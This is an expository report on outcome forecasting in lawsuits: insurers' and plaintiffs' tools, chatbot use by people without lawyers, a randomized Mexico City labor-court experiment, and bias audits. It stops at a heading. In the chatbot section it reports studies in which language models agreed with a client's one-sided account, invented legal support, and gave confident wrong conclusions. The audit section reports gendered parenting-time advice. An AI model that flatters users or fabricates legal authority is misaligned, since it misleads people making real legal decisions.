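The need has probably grown, because individuals are now more often the ones being sued. As debt-collection suits multiplied, injury claims fell from roughly 20% of state civil cases in the mid-1980s to 4% by 2018. The legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2022 about "assembly-line plaintiffs", companies that sue huge numbers of people, most of whom have no lawyer. Such a company can learn from its own files which debtors respond and what they agree to pay.

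A forecast for the debtor could easily mislead her, even if the developer had every court record. Suppose a debt collector files 1,000 suits. In 700 of them, the defendant never responds and loses by default. The other 300 defendants fight, and half of them win. The collector has won 85% of its cases overall, but only half of the contested ones. A program that reported only the 85% would discourage the debtor from responding, and she would then be certain to lose.

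### Forecasts on the plaintiffs' side

Insurers and their lawyers say that plaintiffs now have the better tools. *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving Up Verdicts, Settlements* (Rabb, 2026) reports that some injury firms test their arguments on as many as 1,200 online mock jurors, use large data sets to find sympathetic courts and jurors, and analyze both sides' arguments with AI. A defense lawyer in Massachusetts told Rabb that the injury firm Morgan & Morgan seemed to have detailed information about every potential juror within an hour of seeing the list.

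Mock juries weaken part of Engstrom's argument because they don't require settlement records. A firm presents the case to paid participants, asks what they would award, and repeats this with different arguments. It can then use the range of possible awards to calculate a walk-away value.

Rabb takes an example from *JuryBall*, a book by three trial lawyers who promote the method. A victim of child sexual abuse in New Mexico was offered $15 million to settle. The mock juries indicated that even a bad result at trial would be at least $77 million, and the real jury awarded $485 million. The firm was right that the offer was low, at least compared with the verdict. But the lawyers chose this case for their book, and a single verdict more than six times the predicted minimum is weak evidence about how well calibrated the forecasts are.

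Mock jurors cost less than $60 each, so 1,200 of them cost up to $72,000. That is small next to a $15 million offer, but it is over four times the median car-accident award of 2005. *JuryBall* suggests that big data will soon be needed in cases worth more than $500,000. The method is therefore most useful to people with very serious injuries and of little use for most of the small claims that insurers value with software.

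Other reports of plaintiffs' gains also offer little data. PYMNTS's *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (2026) says that AI helps plaintiffs' firms identify the cases most likely to bring large awards. Okerlund's *AI Is Rewriting the Economics of Litigation* (2026) describes a plaintiffs' lawyer who doubled his caseload with AI and still had more free time. Neither report compares settlements with and without the software. Insurers benefit from blaming plaintiffs' lawyers for rising costs, since that helps them justify higher premiums and argue for limits on lawsuits.

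The figures from Fung and colleagues only partly fit the insurers' claim, because settlements rose much less than jury awards. If software were mainly helping plaintiffs negotiate, settlements should have risen clearly too. Median verdicts were lower when the defendant was insured, which the researchers think may reflect insurers' legal tactics. They did not test the effect of plaintiffs' software. Firms that use forecasts to drop weak cases could also raise the average verdict without making any individual claim worth more.

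Litigation funders can also use forecasts to set their share of the proceeds. Suppose a funder pays $100,000 to bring a $1 million claim and is repaid only from the proceeds. Half of the claims it sees have a 60% chance of winning and half have a 20% chance. If it cannot tell them apart, it needs 25% of the proceeds from each successful claim to break even. A forecast that separates them would lower the break-even share to about 17% for the strong claims and raise it to 50% for the weak ones. Lera and colleagues suggest that better forecasts could make it cheaper to fund good claims in this way, though they did not study what funders do.

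### Chatbots for people without a lawyer

Chatbots are the one tool almost anyone can use. In a 2026 survey by Clio, which sells software to law firms, nearly one in four American adults had asked AI a legal question. *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) adds that 46% would ask AI before contacting a lawyer.

More people are also going to federal court without a lawyer. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) covers civil cases in 89 federal districts, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with a self-represented party stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022, but was about 17% (41,377 cases) in fiscal 2025. The number of such cases was 62% higher than in 2019, while the number in which every party had a lawyer fell by 3%. The increase was largest in suits that require a lot of drafting, which suggests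 that chatbots contributed.

These litigants have not clearly done better as a result. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that complaints flagged as AI-written looked more polished than other self-represented complaints but did worse in court. One possible reason is that easier drafting encourages people to file weak claims. Another is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of models in legal consultations, found that they could accept a client's version of events without checking it and invent legal support for it.

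Giving both sides a chatbot is different from giving them a shared forecast, because sycophancy could push their estimates further apart even if they consult the same one. A plaintiff who describes the accident her way might be told that she has a 70% chance of winning, while the defendant's account might lead the chatbot to estimate her chance at 40%. That 30-point gap would rule out a settlement in the earlier example of a $100,000 claim with trial costs of $10,000 a side, where any gap of more than 20 points does so.

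Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* (November 2026) describes lawyers' complaints that AI gives clients unrealistic expectations and makes cases harder to resolve. In *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026), an Ohio firm's director of operations said that some clients tell their lawyers what outcome to expect based on AI, even against legal advice. Lawyers have an interest in clients trusting them over a chatbot, and their own forecasts are often too confident. These accounts do not show how often the client's forecast was worse than the lawyer's.

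Chatbots can also be wrong while appearing certain. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) measured how often they reached a wrong legal conclusion while stating a confidence of at least 9 out of 10. This happened in 31.7% of all cases for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. A chatbot's stated confidence therefore can't be relied on as a calibrated probability.

There is less evidence on how chatbots value claims for ordinary users. The closest is a study by Pu and colleagues, in which language models predicted compensation in Strasbourg cases and often got the scale of the sum wrong. Those models had the Court's statement of the facts, whereas an ordinary user would usually give a less complete and more one-sided account.

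*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) notes that nobody knows how often chatbots give legal advice, and that there is no empirical evidence on its quality. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit posts about using AI for legal problems, 44.4% of which involved disputes with companies or institutions. About 44% of the posts on housing described a good outcome, compared with 17% of those on family, divorce and probate. People chose whether to post and judged their own results, so these percentages are not success rates. Good outcomes were less common when the other side had more legal help.

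A chatbot may be most useful to someone who would otherwise do nothing. A debtor might learn from it that she can respond to the suit and ask for proof of the debt. She would then probably be better off than if she lost by default, even if the chatbot could not estimate a fair settlement.

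## What happened when litigants in Mexico City were given forecasts

The economists Sadka, Seira and Woodruff gave forecasts to randomly chosen litigants in the Mexico City Labor Court and withheld them from others. This let them compare similar disputes with and without a forecast, which the evidence on Colossus and chatbots does not do. In *Information and Bargaining through Agents* (2018), they found that the forecasts led to more settlements, but only when the worker who was suing was there to receive one. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* (2024) describes the increase as a near doubling of the settlement rate.

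### Claims for severance pay

Mexico has no unemployment insurance. Instead, an employer who dismisses a worker for almost any reason owes at least 90 days' wages, and more than 95% of the court's cases come from workers who say they never got the money. A typical claimant earned $500 to $700 a month and had held the job for about 18 months, according to CSAE's *Bargaining through Agents Podcast Transcript* (2025), an Oxford research center's interview with the researchers.

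The court received more than 35,000 cases a year and finished fewer than 30,000. About 55% of cases settled, compared with roughly 80% of dismissal claims in Australia and the United States, according to figures that Sadka and colleagues cite. On average, workers collected half of the legal minimum. Employers often paid part of the wages in cash, which made the true wage hard to prove, and some made new workers sign an undated resignation letter. More than half of the workers who won a judgment could not collect anything, because a firm could go bankrupt or move its assets to another company.

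Few workers knew how weak their position was, and only 27% knew that the law entitled them to 90 days' pay. In the first group of cases, workers put their chance of winning at 79% on average, while the employers' lawyers put their own side's chance at 68%, which implies a 32% chance for the worker. The estimates therefore differed by 47 percentage points, so a settlement range exists only if the two sides' combined trial costs are at least 47% of the sum at stake.

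### The calculator

The researchers called their forecasting program the calculator. They first built it from 2,158 closed cases in one of the court's 20 subcourts. They later rebuilt it from 5,005 cases in five subcourts, all filed in 2011 and finished by the end of 2015. Its inputs, which included pay, hours, length of service, sex, industry and the items claimed, came from the first document a worker files, so it used nothing that the parties learned later in the case. The researchers tried several machine-learning methods and simpler statistical ones, fitted them to 70% of the cases and chose whichever did best on the other 30%.

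The result was a single printed sheet. One example was for a worker who had earned 350 pesos a day for about six years.

| How the case could end | Probability | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 65.1% | 26,052 pesos |
| The worker drops the case or lets it expire | 29.0% | nothing |
| Court ruling, and the worker collects | 3.4% | 50,925 pesos |
| Court ruling, and the worker collects nothing | 2.5% | nothing |

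The average over all these endings is 18,699 pesos. The same sheet gave the legal minimum for this worker as 44,110 pesos.

The probabilities are skewed because they are based only on closed cases. About 30% of the cases filed in 2011 were still open when the researchers collected their data, and most of those were heading for a ruling or would eventually lapse. About 9% of the closed cases ended in a ruling, but Sadka and colleagues estimate that 25% of all cases do. The forecast of the settlement amount is less skewed, since cases that settle nearly always do so within two years. Staff told the parties that the figures were averages from finished cases and that their own case could turn out differently.

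### Three phases and a leaflet

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | March–May 2016 | October 2016–February 2017 | May 2017–August 2018 |
| Participants | 636 cases at any stage, in one subcourt | 1,096 cases at their first hearing, in five subcourts | 1,929 dismissed workers who had not yet sued |
| Unit of randomization | the case | the day of the hearing | the day the worker came to the court |
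| Who received the forecast | both sides | both sides, on different sheets | the worker |
| Comparison group | a short survey | a short survey | a survey and basic facts about severance pay |

In the first two phases, a trained assistant spent about five minutes explaining the sheet to whoever had come to the hearing. In phase 1 the assistant then asked whether the parties wanted to negotiate with the help of a conciliator, a court employee who helps people settle.

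Phase 2 used different sheets, which showed both sides the typical settlement for a case like theirs. Each side also saw the figure most likely to discourage it from going to trial. The worker saw how often workers collected nothing after a court ruling, and the employer saw the average amount that workers who won had collected.

The extra attention might have encouraged people to settle, regardless of the forecast. To check this, the researchers later gave some litigants a leaflet that advertised the conciliators but had no forecast on it. The leaflet had no effect on settlement.

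In Phase 1, staff asked the parties in a third group to sit down with a conciliator before the hearing. This raised same-day settlement by about five percentage points, as much as the forecast did, according to *Impact of Customized Information and Mediation on Labor Court Settlement Rates*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of social policies. *Labour Justice Reform in Mexico* (Sadka and Molina, 2025) reports a smaller effect, with the settlement rate rising by a quarter.

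### More settlements, if the worker was there

In phase 1, 6% of the cases without a forecast settled on the day of the hearing, and the forecast added about 5 percentage points. The rate without a forecast was higher in phase 2, at 16%, because first hearings produce more settlements. The forecast added about 4 points in that phase, an increase that fell just short of statistical significance.

Workers attended only 18% of the hearings, or about 310 of the 1,732 cases, though their lawyers nearly always came. Splitting the cases by whether the worker attended gives a much clearer result than the overall averages.

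| Worker at the hearing? | Settled that day without a forecast | Effect of the forecast | Settled within about 42 months without a forecast | Effect of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 23% | +15 points | 50% | +9 points |
| No | 11% | +2 points | 44% | −2 points |

The two effects for absent workers are small enough to be chance, but a difference as large as the 15-point effect for workers who attended would arise by chance only about one time in 100.

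The long-run result is less certain than summaries of the study suggest. Seira told CSAE that the effect stayed constant for four years, which would mean the forecast led to settlements that would never otherwise have happened. The nine-point estimate is consistent with that, but a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in six if the forecast had no lasting effect. The forecast may therefore have only sped up some of the settlements. The evidence is somewhat stronger for workers with private lawyers. Among those who attended, the forecast raised settlement by about 21 percentage points on the day and 15 points after 42 months.

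Sadka and colleagues found no effect for workers with public lawyers, who work for the city and charge nothing. That group had only 132 cases, too few to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

Workers who got the forecast before suing also settled more often. In phase 3, 39% of the comparison group settled within two months of coming to the court, and the forecast raised that share by about 6 percentage points. Some workers in this phase also received a letter inviting their former employer to a meeting with a conciliator. *Information and Lawyer Quality* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2019) reports that the effects on settlement were much stronger with the letter, and that the forecast alone did not change how many workers sued. The paper suggests that a forecast has more effect when it comes with an obvious next step.

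Sadka and Molina add that 51% of workers given the letter came to a meeting with their employer, and that 70% of those settled the same day, or about 36% of everyone given the letter. But 39% of the comparison group settled within two months without a letter, so these percentages alone are weak evidence of how much the letter helped.

### A small change in beliefs

The simplest explanation for the extra settlements is that the forecast corrected overconfidence. Workers in phase 3 put their chance of winning at 89% on average, and 44% were certain they would win, but the calculator gave them a 24% chance of collecting anything if the case went to a ruling.

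A minute or two after seeing the forecast, the workers had lowered their estimated chance of winning by only 6 percentage points on average. 30% of them lowered that estimate, and 26% expected a smaller sum than before. The typical worker still thought she would almost certainly win.

A shift from 89% to 83% closes little of the gap between the two sides, so something else on the sheet probably mattered too. The sheet also showed workers how many cases were still unresolved after three years, and the risk of a long wait is a good reason to settle even for someone who is sure of winning. The phase 3 sheet included a statement that conciliation was an attractive strategy for both sides, so it was partly advice. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the probabilities from that of the rest of the sheet.

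People who received a forecast did not generally settle at the calculator's figure. Of the settlements reached with a forecast, 29% were within a quarter of the predicted amount, compared with 24% of those reached without one.

### Whether the lawyers passed the forecast on

When a worker was absent, her lawyer received the sheet and the five-minute explanation. If lawyers had then discussed the forecast with their clients, more of these cases should have settled in the following months. But three and a half years later, absent workers whose lawyers had been given a forecast were no more likely to have settled than absent workers in the comparison group. Sadka and colleagues concluded that private lawyers generally did not share the forecast with their clients.

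Nobody observed those conversations, so the conclusion is an inference. The researchers randomized which cases got a forecast, but they could not randomize which workers came to court, and those who came may have been readier to settle. Two findings count against this explanation. Among cases without a forecast, the gap in settlement rates had narrowed by the end, to 44% for absent workers and 50% for those who attended. Workers were also more likely to attend the earliest and latest hearings of the day, and the court assigns those times at random. Using the hearing times to adjust for who attended barely changed the result. Some lawyers may still have mentioned the forecast to their clients, who gave it less weight than if it had come from a court employee with a printed sheet.

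A lawyer could have had a financial reason to keep quiet. Private lawyers in this court typically charge about 2,000 pesos ($100) to file a case and take 30% of whatever the worker collects. Lawyer and client do not have the same goal when the choice is between a settlement now and a larger, uncertain sum later, even though the percentage fee is meant to give them one.

Suppose an employer offers 20,000 pesos today, and a trial would bring a 25% chance of 120,000 pesos in two years. The lawyer would get 6,000 pesos now from the settlement, or an average of 9,000 later from a trial. If he values money a year away at about 10% less than money today, the trial is worth roughly 7,400 pesos to him, so he prefers it. The worker would get 14,000 pesos now from the settlement, or an average of 21,000 later from a trial. She has just lost her job, and the median worker in the survey discounted the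 future at 50% a year. At that rate, the trial is worth about 9,300 pesos to her, so she prefers the settlement.

Risk widens the difference, because the median lawyer surveyed had more than 30 open cases, while the worker has only one and would have a three-in-four chance of getting nothing from it.

But if the trial in this example took 3,000 pesos' worth of the lawyer's time, he would do better to settle, and he might press a client to take a poor offer. Sadka and colleagues think this matters less in Mexico City because lawyers handle many cases in the same building, so one more hearing takes them little extra time.

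The filing fee also gives lawyers a reason to bring cases with little hope of success. Private lawyers claimed 86% more than public lawyers in similar cases but recovered no more. In around 40% of the cases they filed, the worker paid more in fees than she received. Clients had little control once they had signed the standard power of attorney, which let the lawyer run the case and even drop it.

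### Better forecasts and better lawyers

Workers might avoid these problems by choosing a different lawyer. Many workers found their lawyer through intermediaries on the courthouse steps, who earned a fee for each client they delivered. In phase 3, 19% of the comparison group hired a lawyer this way.

The researchers measured the quality of lawyers by asking eight experienced labor lawyers to rate case filings without knowing who had written them. Lawyers hired through the intermediaries got low ratings. Workers who had seen a forecast hired better lawyers. In *Accessing Higher Quality Justice*, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2025) report that information about likely outcomes halved the market share of the low-quality "ambulance chasers". Another group of workers got help arranging a meeting with a public lawyer. More of them went on to use one, but the researchers found that they were no more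 satisfied.

This may be as valuable as the effect on settlement, because clients who see a forecast before hiring a lawyer don't need the lawyer to pass it on. Clients elsewhere also have little information when choosing a lawyer. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar (2026), in *Competition and Contingency Fees*, examined the websites of 500 American injury lawyers and found that only 4.4% gave any information about the usual fee. They argue that clients also cannot judge a lawyer's quality beforehand. No one has tested whether a forecast would lead American clients to better lawyers.

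### Whether workers were better off

A higher settlement rate helps a court with a backlog, but it could harm workers if they gave up good claims. Sadka and colleagues think the extra settlements instead replaced cases that workers would have lost. By 2020, 48% of the cases with a forecast had settled, compared with 41% of those without. Workers had lost in court in 20% of the cases with a forecast and 27% of those without, and they had won about 6% in both groups.

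That comparison is weak because it combines two phases in which different shares of cases received forecasts. About 71% of the cases with a forecast came from phase 2, compared with about half of the cases without one. Phase 2 cases were all at their first hearing, when settlement is more likely, so some of the seven-point difference may come from the mix of cases. The adjusted estimates are consistent with this, since a 9-point rise for the 18% of workers who attended and a 2-point fall for everyone else average out to about zero. It is still plausible that the forecast mostly helped workers with weak claims, because the extra settlements came disproportionately from cases with modest predicted payments.

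The researchers compared what workers were awarded after fees, with a discount for the wait. For workers who attended, the forecast changed the average by only about 100 pesos, with a margin of error of roughly 3,000 pesos either way. But the typical worker did better in a second analysis, which used a scale that gives more weight to small amounts. On that scale, going from a loss of 2,000 pesos in fees to a gain of 5,000 counts about 25 times as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000. The positive result therefore means that more workers got something instead of nothing, but not that workers as a group received more money.

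Both analyses probably understate the benefit of settling, because they count every court award as paid in full. Two months later, workers in phase 3 who had seen a forecast were also about 7 percentage points less likely to report that they had gone without money for food or stopped paying for a basic service such as electricity. They were not measurably happier or more likely to have a job.

### The four tests of fairness

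The settlements look reasonable by the expected-award test. Workers collected money in 24% of past cases that went to a ruling, and when they did, they got 170% of the legal minimum on average. A worker could therefore expect about 41% of the minimum from a ruling, often after more than two years. The settlement predicted on the example sheet was 59% of the minimum.

A worker who was owed 44,110 pesos and settled for 26,052 gave up two-fifths of what the law guaranteed her. The calculator was trained on cases from years in which employers had avoided paying, so its forecasts presented underpayment as the normal result. Sadka and colleagues acknowledge this and compare providing the forecasts to telling parents how well local schools perform, which helps parents choose but does not improve the schools. The forecasts also carry a risk, because an employer who learns that similar firms settled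 for 59% of the legal minimum has no reason to offer more.

The forecast did little to make treatment more equal. Settlements were only slightly more likely to be close to the predicted amount, and the benefit went to workers who happened to attend their hearing. The calculator also used the worker's sex, so a man and a woman with the same job, pay and length of service could have received different forecasts.

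Workers probably understood their choice better than before. Many had not known what they were asking for in their own lawsuits, and now they saw the legal minimum next to what people like them had collected. Most remained far too confident, though, and the phase 2 sheet showed how often people ended up with nothing but not how much the winners received.

### Who had the forecast, and later trials

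The researchers never gave the forecast to the employer alone. In phases 1 and 2 it was available to both sides, and in phase 3 the worker had it first. The experiment therefore did not test the situation that worries critics of insurers' software, in which a repeat player forecasts thousands of claims and the other side sees only an offer. The forecast also came from researchers who worked with the court and had no stake in the result. A claimant might reasonably be more suspicious of the same figure from an insurer.

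In Phase 3, giving a forecast to only the claimant led to more settlements, whereas in the earlier model of 100 claims it sent the strong claims to trial. The results probably differ because the workers began by overestimating their claims, while the claimants in the model began with a correct average. The results for workers who also got the letter don't show what sharing the forecast adds, because employers received it only if they came to the meeting, where a conciliator was also helping the two sides settle.

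Randomized trials are rare in courts. Sadka and colleagues cite a review that found only 50 in the United States between 1963 and 2015, most of them about mediation and similar alternatives to trial. In the 2024 version of their study, they describe their results as the first experimental evidence from live court cases that reducing gaps in information reduces delay. The Mexico City cases were small claims with a severance formula set by law, in a court where winners often went unpaid, so the size of the effect may not carry over to car accidents or commercial disputes.

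The results influenced Mexican law. A 2019 reform requires most dismissed workers to try conciliation before suing. The worker must attend in person, and Sadka and Molina explain that she may bring a lawyer for support but not to represent her. Conciliation centers must also give both sides neutral legal information. The reform changed the courts and the procedure at the same time, so a rise in settlements since then cannot be credited to forecasts. In January 2025 the researchers told CSAE that they were preparing a new experiment at Mexico City's Conciliation Center, which sees hundreds of people a day, most of whom have not yet hired a lawyer. J-PAL reports that they also plan to test published ratings of lawyers' performance.

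## Testing a forecast for bias and feedback

A program that learns from past cases also reproduces their flaws, as the Mexico City calculator did when it treated years of underpaid severance as normal. The case records may leave out most disputes, or come from courts that awarded some groups less than others. An early error can also grow through feedback, in which people settle at the sums the program forecasts and the developer adds those settlements to its training data.

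### Why judgments are a poor sample of disputes

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, explained why the cases that reach trial tend to be close ones. In their model, every dispute falls on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. In a negligence case, the less care the defendant took, the stronger the plaintiff's claim. Both sides know the standard, but each is somewhat wrong about where the case falls on the line.

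The same mistake matters far more in a case near the standard than in one far from it. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) gives an example in which distance from the standard is measured in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical size of a side's error. Suppose the plaintiff thinks her case lies exactly on the standard and the defendant thinks it is one standard deviation weaker. She puts her chance of winning at 50% and he puts it at 16%. If she thinks her case is two standard deviations below the standard and he thinks it is three, their estimates are about 2% and 0.1%. In the earlier $100,000 example, where a gap of more than 20 points rules out a settlement, the first case would go to trial and the second would settle. A program trained only on cases that went to trial therefore has few clear cases in its data.

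Priest and Klein are better known for predicting that, as both sides' estimates become more accurate, only the closest cases are left to try, and plaintiffs win about half of them whatever the law says. The prediction assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, supplied the missing proofs for some of the theory's claims and disproved others. Real litigation is far from the point at which the 50% figure would hold. Priest and Klein arrived at an American settlement rate of 99% by subtracting the 1% of cases that reached trial, the same method that produced the popular figure of 95%. Klerman and Lee put the rate at about two-thirds, and often at 20% or less in other countries. Nearly all studies of trial win rates have found rates other than 50%.

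The more general claim, that tried cases differ from settled ones, has held up better. Klerman and Lee think the best test is a 2007 study in which David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts review the files of medical malpractice claims, including those that settled. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the claims that involved no error. Suppose 600 of 1,000 claims involve an error. Then 60 of those and 92 of the others would be tried, so 39% of the tried claims would involve an error, compared with 60% of all claims. A program trained on the trials would therefore underestimate the strength of the typical claim.

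The selection effect is not always this strong. Eric Helland, Klerman and Lee used confidential records from New York City lawyers who worked for a share of the proceeds. They found that the average trial award, multiplied by the chance of winning, was almost identical to the average settlement. Anyone who trains a program on judgments therefore has to check how strong the effect is in each kind of case. Klerman and Lee think that changes in win rates can support some conclusions about the law, but Gelbach (2016) calls this view unduly optimistic.

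### Adding settlements to the data

The obvious remedy is to train on settlements too. In *Conflict Analytics*, Cohen, Dahan and Rule argue that programs for negotiators need records of both court decisions and settlements, because most disputes end in a negotiation that leaves no public trace. They point to unusually rich sources such as eBay, which handles more than 60 million disputes a year and has learned from hundreds of millions of closed ones, and New York's arbitration scheme for medical bills after car accidents, which publishes its awards with the names removed. For most injury claims, though, only insurers have such records.

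Settlements are also biased because they record what people were willing to accept. Suppose two claimants each have an expected award of $50,000. One settles for $45,000, while the other takes $30,000 because her rent is due. If claimants short of money are concentrated in certain neighborhoods, a program trained on settlements will assign lower values to claims from those neighborhoods.

### Damages tables and stand-ins for race and sex

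Judgments can also contain unequal treatment. For example, an American court that compensates an injured person for lost future earnings has to estimate what she would have earned. A child has no work history, so expert witnesses have used tables of average earnings, some divided by race or sex. Suppose such a table gives lifetime earnings of $2.0 million for men and $1.6 million for women. If a boy and a girl suffer the same injury and each lose half their earning capacity, he gets $1 million and she gets $800,000.

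According to Harvard Law School, race and gender data are widely used to calculate damages, and no federal law bans the practice. California passed the first state law against it in 2019 (Stanford Law School, *California Bars the Calculation of Tort Damages Based on Race*). New Jersey's law, which took effect in January 2022, also bars damages based on statistical tables alone unless all parties agree (New Jersey Legislature, *Prohibiting discrimination in calculation of certain damages*). A similar New York bill was in committee in January 2026 (BillTrack50, 2025), and a federal bill went to the House Judiciary Committee in June 2025 (Congress.wiki, 2025).

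These laws do not change the awards that a program has already learned from. The District of Columbia's version, set out in the D.C. Council's *Calculating economic damages*, excludes cases resolved before February 23, 2023. A program trained on earlier awards could keep forecasting $800,000 for the girl when a court would now have to award her more. An insurer that used the forecast would offer her too little, even if nobody there had looked at a table divided by sex.

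Deleting race and sex from the data does not remove the bias, because other facts can stand in for them. Suppose courts have awarded $90,000 to members of one group and $100,000 to everyone else for the same injury. Two postcodes have equal numbers of claimants, and the group makes up 80% of the first and 20% of the second. A program that is given only the postcode will forecast $92,000 in the first and $98,000 in the second. Members of the group still get forecasts $3,600 lower on average than everyone else's. People outside the group who live in the first postcode, to whom courts would have awarded $100,000, now get forecasts $8,000 too low. Occupation can have the same effect, since many jobs are held mostly by men or mostly by women.

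A program can also learn the habits of particular judges. Zambrano describes a study in which another team trained a program on asylum rulings by many judges, and then on rulings by six judges chosen because they granted asylum unusually often or rarely. The program's F1 score was 89.8% with the larger group and 93.8% with the six. The researchers took this as a sign that the program was learning who the judge was more than the substance of the claim. But rulings by such judges are easier to predict anyway, so the higher score alone is not strong evidence of this.

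### Comparing errors between groups

A buyer can test a forecast on closed cases that the program did not learn from. Testing for bias also requires knowing which group each person belongs to, which court records often omit. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests for language models, used 1,000 Strasbourg cases, 47% of which did not give the applicant's gender. A language model inferred the gender from the text, but about 15% remained unknown.

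The auditor then checks calibration separately for each group. The numbers here are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases given a 40% chance of winning | 400 | 400 |
| Plaintiffs who won | 160 (40%) | 200 (50%) |
| Error in the forecast | none | 10 points too low |

With 400 cases, chance alone would seldom move the win rate by more than about five points, so the error for group B is probably real. With 100 cases, that margin would be about ten points, and the auditor could not be confident that the error was real.

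For sums of money, the auditor compares the average error between groups and must track whether the forecasts are too high or too low. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a program that predicts 100 months in prison for men and 200 for women when the real sentence is 150 months for both. Both errors are 50 months in size, so a comparison that ignores direction would find no difference.

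The last step is to convert the error into money. If a claim in group B is worth $100,000 and the forecast chance of winning is 40% instead of the true 50%, the expected award falls from $50,000 to $40,000. If both sides rely on the forecast, have equal trial costs and split the saving from avoiding trial evenly, the error lowers the offer by $10,000, or $10 million across 1,000 such claimants. If only the insurer believes the forecast and the claimant knows her true chance, they settle at $45,000, which halves her loss.

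Like the training data, this audit is limited to cases that a court decided. Suppose members of group B have less money for lawyers and take only their strongest claims to trial. They would win more often at trial than forecast, even if the forecasts for the claims they settled were correct.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast can make some mistakes more often in one group than in another. Suppose it gives every claim either an 80% or a 20% chance, and claims in both groups win at those rates. In group A, 700 out of 1,000 claims get 80% and 300 get 20%. In group B, 300 get 80% and 700 get 20%. Of the 620 people in group A who would win, 60 had a forecast of 20%, or about one in ten. In group B, 140 of the 380 who would win had that forecast, or more than one in three. A law firm that turned away everyone below 50% would therefore reject a far larger share of group B's winning claims than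 of group A's.

No adjustment can remove this difference while keeping calibration equal, unless the two groups win equally often or the forecast is perfect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows the tradeoff with a simulation of 20,000 people, each labelled high-risk or low-risk. Setting a separate cutoff for each group made the error rates equal, but the share of high-risk labels that were correct in one group fell from 68.5% to 53.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 75.1% to 72.9%. Calibration matters more for calculating an offer, which depends on the probability, while error rates matter more when someone uses a cutoff to decide which claims to take.

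### Changing only the group

Calibration cannot reveal discrimination by the courts themselves. If judges find for group B less often on the same facts, a forecast that also gives group B a lower chance will look accurate. Auditors therefore also test whether the forecast changes when they change only the person's group in a case file. If the forecast falls by ten percentage points on a $100,000 claim, changing the group has lowered the claim's expected value by $10,000.

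A program can pass this test and still be biased. The program that looked only at postcodes would give the same forecast if only the claimant's race were changed, even though its forecasts for one group were $3,600 lower on average. The result also depends on how the auditor signals the group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues, which used 14.8 million prompts and found that different signals of the same group, such as a name or a dialect, could change both the size and the direction of the measured bias.

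Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, show that such a test needs care. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical care to five recent language models, changing only the applicant's name. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no statistically significant difference between racial groups in any of their 36 planned comparisons. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points. The models also tended to favor whichever applicant came first, and this effect was about as large as any racial difference in the study.

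A null result like this is informative only if the test could have found a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting known differences in the data, and their method reliably recovered the large ones but not the smallest. Rewording the instructions also seemed to produce a racial gap, until they noticed that the two groups had been paired with different applications. They did not test legal forecasts, but an auditor of legal forecasts could make the same mistakes.

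### A parenting dispute with and without names

The most direct recent test of bias in a family case comes from the Czech Republic. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, described a divorcing couple to four language models and asked how the parents should share the care of their children under Czech law. One version called the parents Adam and Eve, and the other called them Parent1 and Parent2. They assigned each of nine problems, such as heavy drinking, large secret debts or violence towards the other parent, to one parent at a time. They ran each combination 20 times and got 2,494 usable answers out of 2,880.

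Eve got more time with the children when she had a problem than Adam did when he had the same problem. But Eve had also taken parental leave and earned less than Adam, so the names may not explain the whole gap. Parent1 and Parent2 differed in the same ways in the neutral version, so subtracting the gap between them from the gap between Eve and Adam gives a better estimate of the names' effect.

| Model | Eve's share minus Adam's | Parent2's share minus Parent1's | Added by the names |
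|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 points | 3 points | 15 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 points | 3 points | 5 points |
| GPT-5 nano | 4 points | −1 point | 5 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 3 points | 3 points | 0 points |

Fifteen percentage points is about 55 days a year with the children, a large difference for negotiating parents. On average, the names did not affect Llama 3.3's results. The models gave Adam and Eve nearly equal time when the problem was secret debt. The researchers call their results preliminary and did not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

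Some of the largest gaps may come from how the models reported their answers. When Eve was violent towards her partner, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave her an average of 68% of the parenting time, compared with 30% for Parent2 in the neutral version. This could reflect a strong bias in favor of mothers, or the model may have listed the two shares in the wrong order, since the other parent in the neutral version got 70%. The researchers generally did not keep the full text of the answers, which would have shown which explanation was right.

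A forecast that favors mothers could also be accurate. Czech courts gave sole custody to the mother in 86.6% of cases in 2012 and 64.5% in 2024. A model that learned from the older rulings would overstate a mother's chances today, while one that ignored sex might understate them. The law is neutral between mothers and fathers, so a forecast that matches the courts' rulings can still depart from the law.

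### Language models in the role of judge or juror

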